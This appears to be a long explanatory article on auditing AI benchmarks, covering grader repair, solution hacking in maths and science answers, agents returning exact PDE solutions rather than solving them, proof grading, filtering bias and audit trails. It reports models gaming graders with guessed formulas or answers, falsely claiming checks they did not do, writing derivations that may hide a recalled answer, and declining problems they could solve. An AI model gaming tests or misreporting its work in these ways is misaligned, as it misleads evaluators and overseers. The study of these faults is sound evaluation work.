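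A repaired grader may reject legitimate solutions even if the reference solution passes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model looks for shortcuts, a second repairs the grader, and a third tries to solve the task without shortcuts. The system keeps a repair only if the third model's solution passes. For KernelBench, the team saved money by running the reference solution instead of the third model. One repair then blocked a legitimate programming tool along with the shortcuts, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use that tool.

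SWE-bench Pro V2 had a stricter check for tasks whose instructions had changed. An engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution attempted the task using only the new instructions, and the builders kept the change only if that engineer's solution passed.

Tasks can also become impossible even if nobody edits them. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. A builder whose tasks depend on live websites has to repeat the reference run regularly or give the agent saved copies of the sites.

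## Judging whether a correct answer came from the intended reasoning

A search for brute-force routes before release finds only the shortcuts that the builder's own agent tries. After models have attempted the benchmark, the builder can read the solutions scored as correct and check whether each used the ability under test. Ren and colleagues did this in August 2026 for thousands of solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for a fault they call solution hacking.

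### What counts as solution hacking

A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, a shortcut replaces the ability that the item is meant to test. Ren and colleagues apply this definition by asking three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the item is meant to test? Guessing an unimportant intermediate value doesn't count.
2. Does the shortcut avoid the ability under test, or is it another legitimate way of using it? A solution isn't a hack just because it differs from the author's.
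3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be sound in one solution and a hack in another. In two chemistry examples, a model had to identify a salt and did so by trying candidate compounds. One solution was sound because it first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. The other was a hack because it recalled thallium sulfate from memory and checked only that compound against the stated share of metal (81%), without calculating the share for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

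Suppose the subset item is meant to test whether a model can derive the count. The three routes to 17,711 then compare as follows.

| Route | Uses the intended derivation? | Establishes the answer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the recurrence and calculate a(20) | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| List every subset with a program and count | No | Yes | Depends on whether experts accept enumeration here |
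| Count for small sets, spot the Fibonacci numbers and continue to 20 | No | No | Hack |

The audit found five recurring strategies. The table shows how often each occurred among the hacks in each subject.

| Strategy | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search: homing in on a value by repeated trial | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration: trying candidates until one fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
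| Pattern guessing: extending a few small cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing: assuming a formula instead of deriving it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing: proposing an answer and checking that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

Numerical search and enumeration make up only about 16% of the hacks in mathematics, so a check for brute force alone would miss most of them. Recalling the answer from memory is a bigger problem. For example, one physics item asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the derivation, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The shares of each strategy are rough, because an early version of the automatic detector agreed with experts on the strategy in only 47.8% of the solutions that both had flagged.

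### How well the detector works

To build the detector, Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions to hard problems, written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled them blind and judged 35.2% to be hacks. The sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate among solutions in general. Only one expert labelled each solution, so there is no measure of how often two experts would disagree, which matters because the definition of a hack depends so much on judgement.

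The detector takes a majority vote of the same three models. The models are given the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer or whether the solution scored as correct, and no model judges its own solutions. The team refined the instructions on 180 of the labelled solutions and kept 120 for a final test, where the detector agreed with the experts 75.0% of the time.

The detector's results were modest. Across both sets, it found 63 of the 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 sound solutions (17%). A detector that called every solution sound would have agreed with the experts about 65% of the time. About a third of the flags were wrong. A builder could therefore use the detector to choose solutions for an expert to read, but shouldn't use it to take credit away from individual answers.

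Ren and colleagues treat all their hack rates as lower bounds because, in a sample where about a third of the solutions were hacks, the detector missed more hacks (40) than it wrongly flagged sound solutions (32). With the same error rates, false flags would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The claim has some further support from three models, whose estimated rates rose in every subject (from 31% to about 37% in mathematics) when the researchers corrected an earlier detector's results for its measured errors. They didn't make this correction for the other eight models, whose rates could be too high or too low.

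### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Let Cᵢ be 1 if solution i has the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ be 1 if it is a hack and 0 otherwise. Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) is the average of Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ) over all n solutions:

DAA = (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ)

This metric is the share of solutions that are both correct and not hacked, which equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of credited answers that are not hacks. For GPT-5.5, that is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%.

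| Model | Reported accuracy | Credited answers flagged as hacks | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest reported accuracy of the 11 models but the third-highest DAA, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, which is one of the three judges. Two votes out of three are enough to flag most models' solutions, but Gemini can't judge its own, so both remaining judges have to flag them. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1's 44.1% comes from about 30 credited answers.

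Hacks were much more common on harder problems. The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook-level problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, counting both correct and incorrect solutions. Part of the rise comes from weaker models, such as GPT-4.1, that the team included on the harder sets. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the rate still rose from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

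Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate, which was 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

The team also tested whether instructions could prevent hacks. One version listed the banned strategies, and another required a proof that the answer was the only possible one. A third explained the grading rule but allowed enumeration where it was the intended method. The fourth required the model to name its method before starting and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model reply that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

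On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest instruction had these effects.

| | Standard prompt | Strongest instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 50.6% | 37.3% | −13.3 |
| Correct and not hacked (DAA) | 41.2% | 35.2% | −6.0 |
| Correct but hacked | 9.4% | 2.1% | −7.3 |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 27.3% | +27.3 |

Hacks account for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost. The other 6.0 points came from answers that the detector classified as sound, so the instruction also suppressed a lot of legitimate work. A milder version that allowed legitimate enumeration did better. In a larger experiment across all three subjects, it cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 12.6%, while DAA barely changed (34.7% to 35.1%).

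Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they hacked, banning shortcuts would have raised DAA. It didn't, so they conclude that the score lost under the ban had come mostly from shortcuts rather than ability. But the models could also decline to answer, and some seem to have done so on problems they could solve. Under the strictest instruction in the larger experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's DAA fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed (43.2% to 42.6%). On contest mathematics, asking for a proof raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, so at that level the models could sometimes derive answers instead of taking shortcuts.

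### Coding agents that could have solved the equation

*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) gives much clearer evidence that taking a shortcut doesn't prove an agent is unable to solve the problem without one. Linghu and Wang tested agents on equations that describe how quantities such as heat vary over space and time. Programs normally solve these equations approximately, by dividing space and time into small steps.

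Benchmark builders often create such tasks backwards. They choose the solution first and then work out the data that would produce it. A simple one-dimensional case is

−u″(x) = f(x), with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

If the builder chooses u(x) = sin(πx), then f(x) must be π² sin(πx). An agent that sees f can recognise the solution and return sin(πx) without solving anything numerically. The grader only compares the output with the exact solution, so the agent passes.

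An agent based on GPT-5.2 attempted 290 tasks, nearly all of this kind, five times each. Of its 1,450 runs, 1,162 passed, but 125 of those returned the exact solution. Linghu and Wang then repeated all the runs with a prompt that required a numerical method and forbade returning the exact solution.

| | Original prompt | Shortcut forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Output was correct | 80.1% | 78.4% |
| Output was correct and the program solved the equation | 71.5% | 78.4% |

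Of the 125 runs that had returned the exact solution, 107 now passed by solving the equation, so the agent usually hadn't needed the shortcut. If the second score is the best measure of what the agent could do, the original score of 80.1% was off by less than two points, whereas removing credit for every shortcut made the score about seven points too low. DAA can understate ability in the same way, because it measures how often a model used an accepted method, not how often it could have.

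Only one agent ran under the original prompt, and it could solve most of these tasks, so results on harder problems could differ. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, found some evidence that models turn to brute force when they are stuck. They gave seven models several hundred difficult puzzles and asked OpenAI's o3 to judge whether each solution relied on exhaustive search or guess-and-check. All the models sometimes used brute force where the human solution didn't, though the stronger ones did so less often. Models used it more on puzzles whose human solution they couldn't summarise accurately, which suggests that they hadn't understood the better method. o3 was also one of the seven models, so it judged some of its own solutions.

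To test whether a model took a shortcut because it could not solve the items properly, a benchmark builder can forbid the shortcut and run the same items again. If the model then solves them properly, it already had the ability. If it answers incorrectly, that is some evidence that it needed the shortcut. If it declines, the result is ambiguous, so the test is worth repeating without the option to decline.

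Removing the shortcut from the benchmark is better still. Linghu and Wang made 32 tasks with no simple formula for the solution and kept the numerical reference answers hidden. Two agents passed all 128 runs on these tasks, and every program solved the equation.

### Whether any valid route should count

People disagree about whether graders should look at the method at all. Bercovich argues that they should grade outcomes, because a task shouldn't require one text editor when another would do, and because a builder often discovers valid approaches only by watching agents try them. He accepts restrictions on the process only to prevent cheating. This view suits practical work, where the person paying for the result mainly cares whether it is right.

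Ren and colleagues start from what people infer from a benchmark's score. If a benchmark is presented as a measure of scientific reasoning, a correct answer found by guesswork doesn't support that claim. They accept any method that experts consider a legitimate use of the ability, even if it differs from the problem author's. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about methods that give a correct result without using that ability.

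A good test case from Ren and colleagues gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and concluded that the primes must be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. They judge this solution to be a hack on each of their three questions.

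They seem to be wrong on the third question, whether the reasoning establishes the answer. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so if the six primes multiply to the given number, they are the only possible answer. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the primes.

It is harder to say whether the search avoids the ability under test, because the paper doesn't describe the intended derivation. Taking the sixth root was already useful reasoning, and it left only 35 odd numbers to test. The method would also work for much larger numbers, since six consecutive primes of 100 digits typically span little more than a thousand numbers, which a computer could test quickly. The case for grading the outcome is stronger in this example. A benchmark builder who wants to exclude this method could ask for primes that aren't close together.

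Another of their examples, which supports the opposing view, asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. Those checks don't show that the formula holds for 1,038 points, and the model gave no argument that a longer tour is impossible. The answer was right, but the solution gives little reason to trust the model on a similar problem where the obvious pattern fails.

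Grading final answers alone works only if the benchmark has enough items on which the usual shortcuts give wrong answers, so that bad methods lower the score. Otherwise, a benchmark of reasoning should report both ordinary accuracy and DAA, and its builder should decide which methods count as valid before seeing any model's solutions.

### Grading proofs

Asking for proofs avoids part of this dispute. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue that models can reach correct final answers through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration. They add that most practical uses of these models in mathematics need a proof or an explanation. Their benchmark therefore includes proof problems from new competitions. Experts write a marking scheme, and two of them independently grade each anonymised solution.

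Proof grading tests whether a solution proves its answer, regardless of how the model found it. Of the two disputed examples, the six primes would earn full marks, since the multiplication and unique factorisation prove the answer. The tour formula would earn few or no marks without an argument that no longer tour exists. On the subset item, a model could discover the Fibonacci pattern from small cases and still earn full marks by proving the recurrence.

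In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four final-answer competitions, while the best models scored just under 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems differed, as they did between Luong and colleagues' short-answer and proof sets, so the gap doesn't show how much of the higher score came from guessing.

The gap has since closed, at least for contest problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on the same project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 97% on two leading final-answer contests. The olympiad had only six problems, but the improvement is large, since the best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just below 5% on that year's proofs.

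Marking proofs also takes less work than it used to. For the 2026 contest, a panel of three models graded the solutions before people reviewed them. The panel gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 46.4%, close to the final 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, grading alone, gave it 66.1%, so relying on a single model judge would have been risky. The model grades may have influenced the human reviewers, who worked second.

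A convincing proof can still be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* also altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 71.7% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. Benchmark builders could use these false proofs to test a proof grader, which should reject all of them.

### Comparing the model's solution with the author's

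A check that takes less work is to compare each correct solution with the problem author's. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOOHAK* for 112 of their benchmark's research-level mathematics problems, each solved by at least one model. They checked whether the model's solution and the author's relied on the same core ideas. As far as they know, no model found a correct solution using reasoning that the author didn't already know.

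This check is practical because it needs only two solutions and someone who understands both. It can expose an easy route that the author overlooked, so the author can change the problem before release. But Son and colleagues don't say how similar the ideas had to be, so it's hard to tell whether the problems had no shortcuts or the comparison was lenient. The check also can't be applied to a problem that no model has solved. When the ideas differ, the model may have found another good proof, so the reviewer should read the solution closely before treating the difference as a fault.

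### What a written solution can hide

All these checks depend on what the model wrote, which may not be how it found the answer. A model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a plausible derivation of it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its answer. Instructions against shortcuts could make this worse, because telling a model how it will be graded gives it an incentive to hide a guess. Ren and colleagues let models decline partly to reduce that incentive.

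Some claims in models' written solutions are false. In one solution, a model said it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The automatic auditor accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A judge that only checks whether the work looks careful will miss errors like this.

Checking solutions for errors can't replace checking them for shortcuts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained an error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. One of those two questions asked how a violin's resonance frequency changes. The model argued from a fall in amplitude instead and got the direction right by chance.

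Two in 154 is far below the hack rates that Ren and colleagues report, but the two studies counted different things. The physics study didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't justified it, so a correct formula recalled from memory would pass. Ren and colleagues would call that a hack if the item was meant to test the derivation.

The reader should judge the solution before learning whether the answer is correct. In the physics study, eight models looked for errors with and without the reference answer. Having it helped them find errors in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 that ended in a correct one. In a further test, seven of the models received the solution's own wrong answer labelled as correct. Without an answer, these models had located the exact error in 177 cases, counting each model's verdict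 on each solution separately. In 98 of those cases, the same model now passed the flawed solution.

Code is easier to check than prose because a reviewer can run it again, and the reviewer shouldn't rely on reading alone. Linghu and Wang had 90 programs that were too complicated for their automatic classifier. Two experts agreed that 42 of them hadn't validly solved the equation, and disagreed on 47 of the other 48. The researchers then changed the data in each task and ran the programs again, since a real solver's output should change with the data, while the output of a program that returns a stored or recovered solution should not. None of the 90 returned the exact solution. Some of the conflict between this result and the experts' judgments was about definitions, because 27 of the 42 programs worked only for problems with the same special structure, and the researchers chose to count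 those as valid.

For a written answer, the nearest equivalent is to ask a close variant of the problem. As the earlier subset example showed, this can expose a memorised answer, but not one reached by continuing a pattern without proof.

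## Combining the checks and reporting what they removed

Reading solutions for shortcuts takes a lot of expert time, so a builder should first run the checks that need less of it and deal with the items that fail. The order also affects accuracy, because a check can give a misleading result if something it relies on is broken.

### The order of the checks

| Step | Check | What it assumes | Cost per item |
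|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grader tests and reference run | The key is right | Seconds of computing |
| 2 | Solution-given test | The grader works, and the solver can follow a solution | A few short model runs |
| 3 | Independent solving | The grader works, and the models can solve the item | Many long model runs |
| 4 | Length screen | The reference solution is correct | Almost nothing |
| 5 | Brute-force search | The key is right | Up to hours of agent time |
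| 6 | Expert review of disagreements | The earlier checks flagged the right items | Hours of an expert's time |

The length screen comes fourth, even though it takes very little compute, because the first three checks may lead the author to rewrite the solution. Its main use is to show which items should get the longest brute-force search.

If two checks don't depend on each other, they can be run in whichever order costs less. Suppose check A costs $1 per item and rejects 10% of items, while check B costs $5 and rejects 20%. Running A first costs an average of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = $5.50 per item, and running B first costs 5 + 0.8 × 1 = $5.80. In general, the check with the lower ratio of cost to rejection rate should go first.

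A repaired item has to start again from step 1, because the earlier results are for a different item. For example, if a reviewer adds the missing circle to the subset item's statement, the models' earlier answers of 17,711 can't be used to judge whether the repaired item is sound or hard. If only the key or the grader changes, the builder can regrade the saved answers without running the models again, which is a reason to save every answer.

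A late correction can also invalidate the result of an earlier check, as at the Leipzig workshop. Contributors first entered a question and its answer, and five models attempted it. Contributors wrote a worked solution only if the question passed this difficulty test. Stump and colleagues report that in several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. In those cases, the difficulty test had compared the models' answers with a wrong one, so a question that looked hard might have been easy.

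### Keeping only the items that models fail

Many builders make their benchmark harder by running strong models on the candidate items and keeping only those the models fail. This filtering is the main hazard in the process, because a model is also marked as failing an item when the answer key is wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items are broken, and no answer to them is ever scored as correct. The table shows what remains after the filter, and then after a solvability check that removes 80% of broken items and 5% of sound ones.

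| Items kept | Sound | Broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Unsolved, if models solve 70% of sound items | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| The same, after the solvability check | 271 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Unsolved, if models solve 90% of sound items | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| The same, after the solvability check | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, even if builders write their items just as carefully. The filter also discards the items whose answer keys have the best evidence behind them, since a model reaching the reference answer without seeing it is a good sign that the key is right.

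*Hard or Mislabeled?* gives a general formula for this effect:

share of kept items that are broken = π × c / f,

where π is the share of all candidates that are broken, c is the share of broken items that pass the filter, and f is the share of all candidates that pass it. In the 70% case, this is 0.05 × 1 / 0.335, or 15%.

The same study measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% were mislabelled. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind of difficult image a benchmark builder wants.

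The calculation assumes that every broken item passes the filter, but a filter can raise the share of broken items even when it removes many of them. In the ImageNet data, only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images had a label that none of the 66 classifiers predicted, presumably because the classifiers often made the same mistake as the original labellers. But the same was true of fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images, so most of the images in this group were still wrongly labelled.

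The calculation also assumes that the solvability check works as well on hard items as on easy ones. If it catches only half of the broken items, 25 remain in the 70% case and the broken share is about 8%. If it wrongly rejects 20% of the sound items instead of 5%, the broken share rises only to 4.2%, but the builder loses 57 sound items.

Careful review after filtering can leave a benchmark that is both sound and hard. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet images. According to both relabellings, 444 of these images showed only the labelled object. Other models scored 22% on the whole filtered set and 44% on the 444 verified images, so the verified set was still difficult. ImageNet-A, a published benchmark of images that a classifier had misclassified, also seems to have avoided a build-up of wrong labels. People selected clear images after the filtering,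 and one annotator later found wrong labels on 10% of them, about the same rate as in ImageNet. Restricting the filter to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes also made errors less concentrated.

### When two checks miss the same items

Whether a second check with the same error rates would remove the last 10 broken items in the 70% case depends on which items it misses.

| Second check | Sound items left | Broken items left | Share broken |
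|---|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Its misses are independent of the first check's | 257 | 2 | 0.8% |
| It misses the same items | 257 | 10 | 3.7% |

In the last row, the second check does slight harm because it removes only sound items. Combining the reference run with the solution-given test has nearly the same effect, since neither can catch an error that the solution shares with the key. Either one is better paired with independent solving.

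Even checks that use the same data can complement each other to some extent. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found that none of their own statistics caught every invalid question. Flagging an item when it fails any check will therefore catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

### The Leipzig rule and Humanity's Last Exam

The Leipzig organisers used a fairly mild filter, accepting a question if at most three of the five models solved it. Suppose at least four models would solve 20% of the sound items in the earlier example. The filter would then keep 760 sound items and 50 broken ones, raising the broken share only from 5% to about 6%.

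After filtering, the organisers also had a language model review the questions. It flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and three removals. During later evaluations, the organisers corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The three removals and four corrections make seven serious faults in roughly 103 questions. By September 2026, at least one model had solved 99 of the remaining 100, which is good evidence that nearly all the answers are correct. It is weaker evidence for the three that the organisers changed to match a model's answer.

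Humanity's Last Exam used a much stricter filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, reports that an exact-answer question passed only if every model tested got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Human review then reduced these to 6,000 candidates and finally to 2,500 public questions.

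At that pass rate, even a small share of broken attempts would matter. If 3% had been broken and all of those had passed, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000. The next step was poorly suited to removing them, because the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution. The $500,000 prize pool also gave writers an incentive to find questions that models failed, and a mistaken answer key would help a question pass.

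Several groups later audited the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole public set in *HLE-Verified*.

| Audit | Questions covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% had answers that published research contradicts or that mislead |
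| The benchmark's builders | Samples from the whole set | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% |
| The benchmark's builders | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound as released, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

Part of the difference between 29% and 18% comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. The builders used several reviewers and let the authors respond. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the builders' figure would have been 25% rather than 18%.

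Zhai and colleagues had experts review each question and answer, and had models attempt each question eight times. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. In total, 73% of the questions were revised or marked "uncertain", but that doesn't mean they were all wrong. Some revisions changed only the author's working, and "uncertain" often meant that nobody on the team could tell whether the question was wrong.

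Model scores give a better idea of how many faults affected the results. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 percentage points across all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those whose statement or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the total (9.95/38.04). The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same figure.

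GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%, which means many of them had seemed hard only because they were faulty. To keep a benchmark difficult, its builder therefore has to run repaired questions through the difficulty filter again and then recheck the ones that pass.

### Removing too many items that code can solve

The brute-force check is also a model-based filter, and it can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a code agent solves 30 of a benchmark's 100 items by search. Model A is good at writing programs and solves all 30, plus 40 of the other 70. Model B solves 15 of the 30 and 42 of the other 70. On the full benchmark, A leads by 70% to 57%. If the builder removes those 30 items, B leads by 60% to 57%.

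The right ranking depends on what the benchmark is for. Model B's lead is the relevant one if the score should reflect reasoning without a computer. If the score should predict how useful a model is to a mathematician, removing the 30 items hides a real strength of model A.

The filter may also discard good mathematics. Mathematicians routinely compute small cases, look for a pattern, and search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) similarly argues that filters in general can remove whole skills that the task requires because the filtering model already has them.

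The effect of code on scores can also change quickly. In spring 2026, the Leipzig organisers turned off code execution because the models ran brute-force computations that timed out, and generally did worse than without code. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one. Code may not account for the whole difference, because the run with code also used a higher effort setting, and the run without it left 16 questions unanswered, often after using up its budget on web searches. Still, a code-based filter could remove quite different items depending on when the builder runs it.

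It is better to remove an item only when someone has read the program that solved it and concluded that it used search instead of the ability being tested. The builder can label the other items solved by code and report scores with and without them. Keeping a random sample of the items that the filtering models solved also helps the benchmark cover skills those models already have.

### What to publish

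In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that coding benchmarks follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for that part.

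Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI published its overall findings both times but didn't release labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate scores using only the tasks it considered sound. He wants companies' internal benchmarks to meet the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing the benchmark's contents or vetting process.

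At its most basic, such a record gives the number of items removed at each step and the reasons. The published figures for Humanity's Last Exam show how many questions remained after each stage, but not how many were removed because of a wrong answer. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of image-and-text benchmarks, is more informative because it reports, for each dataset, how many questions every model failed and how many of those a model judge then removed as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. On ChartQAPro, a set of questions about charts, every model failed 693 of the 1,948 questions, and the judge removed 335 of them.

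The record should also give the models, prompts, budgets and dates used for each check. Readers need to know which models did the filtering, because the filter lowers those models' scores. For example, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it was one of the models that had to fail a question before the question was accepted. The grader matters too, and *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, recommends naming the judge model and its provider with every score.

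To estimate how many bad items remain, the builder needs experts to examine a random sample of the items that passed, because the number removed doesn't show how many were missed. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 corrected many answer keys, but its builders looked mainly at questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's overall error rate is still unknown. If the error rate were around 15%, a random sample of 200 items would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points.

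Estimating how many faults a check catches is harder, because a random sample may contain very few faults. At a fault rate of 5%, 200 items would include about ten broken ones. The builder can add items with deliberately altered answer keys or statements, though these may be easier to detect than natural mistakes. The report should include both the rate of false flags and the rate of missed faults. The detector of solution hacking, for example, wrongly flagged few sound solutions but found only 61% of the hacks.

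Scores from before and after corrections are useful only if readers know which items each score covers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, auditors cut the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But they had examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in earlier runs. If it also scored zero on the 86 dropped questions in the main run, dropping them would alone raise its score to 82%. The dropped questions may well have been faulty, but a fairer audit would include some questions the model had answered correctly, and would report both the old and new scores on the remaining 116.

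Each release needs a version number and a list of changes, like Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath. Otherwise, errors can persist in other people's work. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty answer keys from MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that had reused the questions, sometimes in many variants.

Results for each item also let other people look for faults that the builder missed. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) used the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions to estimate which abilities each question measures. It found that, on a benchmark of harmful requests, the questions about reproducing copyrighted text had much less to do with safety than the others.

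The builder should set a date for repeating the checks. The Leipzig organisers ran new models on their questions four months after the workshop, and they treat the series of dated results, rather than any single score, as their main finding. They warn that later models may have an unfair advantage, because the questions have been public since June 2026 and many of the research papers behind them are now appearing.

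The main difficulty with publishing a full audit trail is that the more a builder reveals about individual items, the more easily the answers can end up in training data. A builder who needs to keep the questions private can still publish an identifier for each one, with its check results, its revision history and every model's score on it. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores without the doubtful items, but they would have to trust the builder's judgement about which items are doubtful, unless an independent reviewer has access to the questions.
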